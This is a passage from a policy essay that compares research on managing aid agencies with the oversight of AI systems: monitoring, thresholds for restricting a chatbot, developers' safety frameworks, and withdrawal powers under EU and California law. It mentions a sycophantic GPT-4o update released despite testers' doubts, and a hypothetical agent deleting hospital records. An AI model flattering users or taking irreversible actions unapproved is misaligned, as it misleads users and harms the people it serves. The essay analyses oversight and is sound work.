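Honig deals with part of this problem by comparing each agency only with itself. If an agency adds a point to every score, the extra point cancels out when Honig compares its projects in stable countries with its projects in fragile ones. The method fails if an agency rates projects more generously in some settings than in others. Suppose an agency that trusts its field staff also accepts their word about projects in places that headquarters can't visit. Its ratings would stay high in fragile countries even if its projects did worse there. Honig points out that ratings fall as countries become more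 fragile, so agencies aren't declaring success wherever nobody can check. But the freer agencies may still rate projects in fragile countries more generously than other agencies do.

The measure of autonomy is also indirect. Honig built it from surveys of how donors behave, such as whether they use the recipient's purchasing system and whether their aid must be spent on suppliers from the donor's own country. A separate survey of aid experts gave similar results. But the study covers only nine agencies, and the freer ones may differ from the rest in other ways, such as the quality of the staff they attract. The study is therefore good evidence that something about the freer agencies helps them in difficult places, but weaker evidence that a constrained agency would improve if it gave its staff more freedom.

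### The case for monitoring and feedback

World Bank projects with good monitoring tend to get better ratings. Raimondo (2016), in *What Difference Does Good Monitoring & Evaluation Make to World Bank Project Performance?*, examined 1,385 projects evaluated between 2008 and 2014. She matched projects with good monitoring to poorly monitored ones that were similar in characteristics such as size, sector and the quality of the country's government. The well-monitored projects scored between 0.13 and 0.40 points higher on the Bank's six-point scale, depending on whether the Bank's independent evaluators or the project's own team gave the score.

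Part of this difference may come from the scoring rules. The Bank's evaluators must lower a project's rating if the evidence for its success is weak, so if two projects did equally well, the one with poor data would get the lower score. Raimondo used the teams' own ratings as a check because the teams gave them before anyone had rated the monitoring. That reduces the problem, but a team may guess what the evaluators will say. A skilled manager may also produce both good data and a good project, although the link held when Raimondo compared projects that had the same manager.

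The Center for Global Development's *Is Good Monitoring and Evaluation the Secret to Success* found a similar link in projects completed from 2009 to 2020, though more than 16% of the projects with good monitoring were still rated less than satisfactory. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2021* reports that the Bank's indicators don't always measure development results well.

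A randomised programme in the Democratic Republic of Congo avoids many of these problems. *The Governance of Non-Profits and their Social Impact* (Fangwa, Flammer and colleagues, 2022) studied 999 health centres. The programme gave 674 of them payments that depended on the amount and quality of their care. Auditors visited every quarter, checked the figures, explained what was going wrong and helped staff write a plan for the next quarter. Local associations checked that patients existed. The other 325 centres received about the same amount of money without the conditions, audits or advice.

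Little changed in the first year. Over the following five quarters, centres in the programme provided about 25% more services per employee than the comparison group. Stillbirths and recorded deaths of newborns fell by 3.2 per 1,000 births, about a third of the earlier rate. Fangwa and colleagues also checked whether centres had improved their figures by sending risky pregnancies elsewhere, but deaths didn't rise at other facilities in the same districts.

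The outcome data come from health ministry records, not from a survey of families. Before the programme, those records showed newborn deaths in only 0.17% of births, in a country where about 7% of infants died in their first year. Many newborns probably died at home and were never recorded. The trial therefore gives good evidence that care at the centres improved, but it can't show how much infant mortality fell in the surrounding villages.

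### Whether paying for results improves health services

The Congolese trial doesn't show that payment alone would have worked. Fangwa and colleagues cite a study of an earlier scheme in the country, covering 152 health facilities, some paid according to the services they provided and others paid a fixed amount. Patients used the facilities paid by service slightly less than those paid a fixed amount. Staff seem to have lost motivation because they didn't know how to meet the targets. In interviews about the later programme, staff and auditors said that the quarterly advice was essential, and that the payments gave people a reason to follow it. Similarly, at Penda's clinics in Kenya, warnings from an AI tool did little good until managers began coaching the clinicians.

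No group in the trial received only the audits and advice, so nobody can say how much the payments added. Clist (2016) argues that paying for results is the best choice in a fairly small range of cases, and that many of its claimed gains may be illusory because the same indicator both measures performance and determines the reward. A funder who wants to reproduce the Congolese results should therefore provide the advice as well as the bonus, and measure the outcome with an indicator that doesn't affect anyone's pay.

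### Civil servants in Nigeria and Ghana

Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, used independent engineers' assessments of how far some 4,700 Nigerian government projects had progressed, a better measure of success than agencies' own ratings. They also surveyed the organisations responsible about how they managed their staff. Organisations that gave officials more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those with more incentives and monitoring completed fewer. The working-paper version puts the fall in completion at 14% and reports that 38% of the projects never started.

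Rasul (2017) describes the same pattern in a study of nearly 3,000 civil servants and 3,628 projects in Ghana. Neither study assigned management styles at random, so organisations already in trouble may have responded by watching their staff more closely. Rasul and Rogger offer another explanation, that officials have many tasks and the incentives direct them to the wrong ones.

The Nigerian result is awkward for Honig as well as for supporters of control. Rasul and Rogger explain in *Managing bureaucrats* that most of the projects involved construction, and that anyone can check whether a building is finished. On Honig's account, targets should therefore have worked fairly well. One possible answer is that the building is easy to check but the official's contribution isn't, since much of the job is getting approvals and chasing money from other offices.

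"Monitoring" also means different things in these studies. In the World Bank projects with the best ratings for monitoring, teams discussed the data at regular staff meetings and used it to remove bottlenecks. In Congo, the auditors gave advice and came back three months later. At USAID in South Africa, staff counted attendance because headquarters needed a number. Measurement seems to help most when the results reach people who can use them to do the job better, and to do the most harm when it is mainly meant to reassure somebody far away.

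### Safety staff and regulators

Much safety work at AI companies meets both of Honig's conditions. New models behave in ways nobody planned for, and the best result is often an accident that didn't happen. Testers paid for each fault they report will report many small ones, and testers paid for each test they complete will choose tests that are quick to run. Neither count shows whether they would have found a serious fault.

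Testers also have soft information. Some testers at OpenAI had doubts about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o but couldn't support them with a test result, and the company released the update. Intuition can be wrong, and a company that delayed a release whenever a tester felt uneasy would release very little. A reasonable rule would require somebody to investigate such a warning before release and record why they accepted or rejected it.

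The same applies to a regulator's inspectors. In Gujarat, inspectors who chose which factories to visit reduced pollution more than random visits would have. But inspectors can grow too close to the companies they visit, or make mistakes. Honig suggests reviews like those hospitals hold after an operation goes badly, in which colleagues examine the decision and the reasons for it. A regulator could review a few of each inspector's cases this way, including some where the inspector took no action.

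Honig's argument doesn't justify giving the AI companies themselves the same freedom, because it relies on field staff who largely share their agency's aims. An AI company has commercial aims that sometimes conflict with the public's. Honig's *Managing Better* (Center for Global Development, 2020) also acknowledges that some people will abuse a policy of trust. A regulator can let a company choose its methods, but needs its own evidence of the results.

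Regulators will often set targets even where targets work badly. A World Bank executive director told Honig, in Honig's paraphrase, "I know that when I set targets, I don't get what I want," but added that targets were the only way to steer the system. A regulator with twenty staff and hundreds of companies to supervise will feel the same pressure. It can resist some of that pressure by setting fixed targets only for what it can check. For the rest, it can require a reasoned account and have a specialist question it.

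### Rules for models

Developers face a similar choice between giving a model fixed rules and training it to use judgment. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies mostly on judgment, but it also lists a few things the models must never do, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties.

Honig's findings give this approach only limited support. Fixed rules fail in AI, as in aid, because nobody can foresee every case. But DFID's advisers could use their judgment well because they lived in the municipalities and got to know the people. A model can usually draw only on the conversation and any files or tools it has been given, and the user may be lying. Its mistakes can also recur wherever people use it.

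Natsios borrows a useful distinction from the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who sorted public agencies by whether managers can see the work, the results, both or neither. Aid managers often can't see the work but can sometimes see results, such as fewer deaths. With AI it is often the other way round. A developer can read every step an agent took and still not know whether the advice helped. Fixed targets are therefore most useful where the result is visible too:

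| Task | Is the setting predictable? | Can somebody check the result soon? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying an income limit to a benefit claim | Yes, until the rules change | Yes, against the written rules | A fixed accuracy target |
| Summarising a resident's letter | Mostly | Yes, against the letter | A target, with a random sample checked by people |
| Repairing software | Partly | Partly: tests show whether it runs, but may miss a security flaw | Automatic tests, then review by a programmer |
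| Advising somebody in distress | No | Seldom | Judgment within a few firm limits, with expert review of cases |
| Deleting records or making a large payment | Varies | Sometimes, but too late | No action without a person's approval |

Honig's two conditions leave out how much harm a mistake could do, which is in the last row. If an adviser's judgment fails, an aid agency usually loses some money and a few months, which it can accept in return for better results elsewhere. If an AI agent wrongly deletes a hospital's records, success in a thousand other tasks doesn't make up for it. A firm rule can be right even in an unpredictable setting if it prevents something irreversible and doesn't stop much useful work.

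### When monitoring becomes paperwork

Aid recipients can meet a target by creating the appearance of an institution. Buntaine, Buch and Parks (2014) sorted the targets in World Bank environmental projects by whether they concerned a government agency's form, its activities or its function. A new law or department is a matter of form, while cleaner rivers would be evidence of function. Form targets were easier to meet and to maintain. Countries that depended more on aid, or were less likely to achieve functional targets, tended to choose form targets.

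An AI company can publish a safety policy, appoint a committee and file a monitoring plan without reducing the number of harmful answers. These measures are still worth requiring, because a regulator can hardly hold a company to a plan that doesn't exist. But they are outputs, and a regulator who counts them as results makes the mistake that the logframe's designers warned about in the 1970s.

Legal duties can make this worse. The OECD's *Making policy evaluation happen* warns that formal requirements to evaluate can create a fear of sanctions, which discourages experiments. It also warns that an overly strict system can turn institutions into formalistic bureaucracies. A company that expects a fine for every weakness it records will tell its staff to record fewer.

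One way to recognise paperwork is to ask what anyone would do differently if a figure changed. The city spends 100 hours a month grading its chatbot's answers. If it would keep the chatbot unchanged whether accuracy was 95%, 90% or 80%, those hours are wasted, however careful the grading. If nobody can name a result that would change a decision, the city should either decide what result would or stop collecting the figure. The exception is a record that may be needed for a later investigation, such as a log of an agent's actions.

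### What happens when an indicator crosses its line

A threshold agreed in advance makes a bad result harder to explain away, but it has to allow for chance. The city's limit is that at most 1% of the chatbot's answers may wrongly discourage a claim. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the city's monthly sample of 500 will contain five such answers on average, but six or more in about 38% of months. If the city switched off the chatbot each time that happened, residents would lose a service that was within its limit.

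Two thresholds work better. At six errors, caseworkers could spend about 230 hours grading the rest of that month's answers, roughly 1,200. At ten, the city could stop the chatbot from telling anyone that they don't qualify, and refer those questions to a person until it finds the cause. Ten or more errors would appear in only about 3% of months if the true error rate were 1%, and in just over half if it were 2%. At 2%, most of the remaining months would still have at least six errors.

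The plan should name a person, such as the head of the benefits office, who can restrict the chatbot the same day without asking the team that runs it. It should also specify who can lift the restriction and what evidence that person needs. If a committee has to meet first, the chatbot may give wrong answers for another month.

The power to withdraw a system is of little use if people can't manage without it. The city has closed its telephone advice line, so switching off the chatbot would leave residents with nobody to ask. Keeping a small telephone team would cost money every year, but it would make the threat to withdraw the chatbot credible. Companies can also find it hard to withdraw a system. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users who were attached to the old model protested, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. A developer that publishes a model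 for download can't recall the copies.

The largest developers have published thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with making biological weapons. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release once a model reaches the "High" level, and also during development once it reaches "Critical". At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Anthropic created a Responsible Scaling Officer to help run its policy. Responsibility is therefore fairly clear, but all of these people work for the company or sit on its board.

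The companies can also move the thresholds. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. The February 2026 version dropped that unconditional promise. The change may have been justified, since a company that pauses alone may be overtaken by a less careful one. But a commitment that a company can withdraw when it becomes a burden gives outsiders much less protection than one that can't be changed without someone else's consent.

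California's frontier AI law partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish their frameworks, follow them, and publish the reasons for any important change. The state can fine developers that break these rules, but the law gives it no specific power to withdraw a model. In 2024, the governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models.

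The EU's AI Act goes further. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, though this duty is among those postponed until at least December 2027. National authorities can order a system off the market if its provider fails to correct it. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act largely lets authorities judge when to use these powers, and Honig's argument suggests this discretion is sensible for risks nobody has foreseen. For risks that regulators already understand, a published threshold would give companies clearer warning and make inaction easier to notice.

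### Findings that arrive too late

An aid project's final report often appears after the agency has designed the next project, because staff want the new one to begin when the old one ends. Even an accurate report may therefore come too late to change anything. If agencies learn mainly while planning, as Vähämäki and colleagues found, the obvious remedy is to deliver a rougher finding before planning starts.

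AI gives evaluators less time. The results of the second Penda trial took almost a year to appear. If a developer replaces its model every four months, it will have released at least two newer models before such a study comes out. The developer can then say, perhaps correctly, that the findings no longer apply.

But much of what an evaluation finds doesn't depend on the model. If caseworkers reject claims because the chatbot never mentions a required form, a more capable model with the same instructions may not mention it either. The city should separate findings about the model from those about everything around it, such as its instructions, and act on the latter at once.

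For faults in the model itself, the city can assume that a known fault is still there until the new version passes a test for it. Each fault found in use would become a test case, so the next release would still be tested for faults found last year. These tests would miss faults that only the new model has, and the developer might train on any test cases it saw, so the city would need some fresh cases each time.

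Studying slow harms, such as caseworkers losing the ability to judge claims without help, requires following the same people through several versions of the AI system. Politicians will have to wait for the results, as Natsios did with the Afghan clinics.

### The end of USAID's evaluation work

All this depends on someone continuing to fund the measurements. In January 2025 the new US administration froze most foreign aid. By March it had cancelled more than 80% of USAID's programmes, and on 1 July the State Department took over what remained.

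The closure of USAID also ended its monitoring and evaluation. The agency's website disappeared at the start of February, along with the public library that held decades of project reports and evaluations, though outsiders had saved copies of some of them. Studies stopped partway through when the projects they followed lost funding. A famine warning system that USAID had funded since the 1980s went offline for months. On 10 February the agency's inspector general warned that the cuts had badly weakened the agency's ability to oversee humanitarian aid, and that nearly $500 million of food was at risk of spoiling. The president dismissed him the next day.

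The most serious loss for other countries was probably the Demographic and Health Surveys. USAID had paid for more than 400 of these household surveys in about 90 countries since 1984, but cancelled the programme in February 2025. Private funding later allowed some of the unfinished surveys to continue. Researchers had used the surveys to compare the Millennium Villages' results with those of the surrounding regions, and had used surveys of this kind to find the gap in Gavi's vaccination figures. Without them, a funder has to rely more on reports from the governments and charities it pays. Gaps in the data are also hard to fill later, because researchers can't go back to 2025 to ask families about their children's health.

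USAID used about 200 standard indicators, and many more for particular projects, partly because it had to justify itself to Congress every year, but this did not save it. Honig had contrasted its insecure position with that of DFID, which had its own cabinet minister and a budget protected by law. Such a law gives an agency some protection, but a government can change it or find a way around it. The British government merged DFID into the foreign ministry in 2020 and cut the aid budget the following year.

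Public bodies that test AI face the same risk. The American centre that published the study by Rao and colleagues was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the government renamed it and changed its priorities. A levy on developers, like the central fund that paid Gujarat's auditors, would make an evaluator less dependent on a yearly budget, though a government could still abolish the levy. Having more than one funder would also help, as would keeping copies of the data and test results in several countries. People could rescue parts of USAID's library only because the agency had published it.
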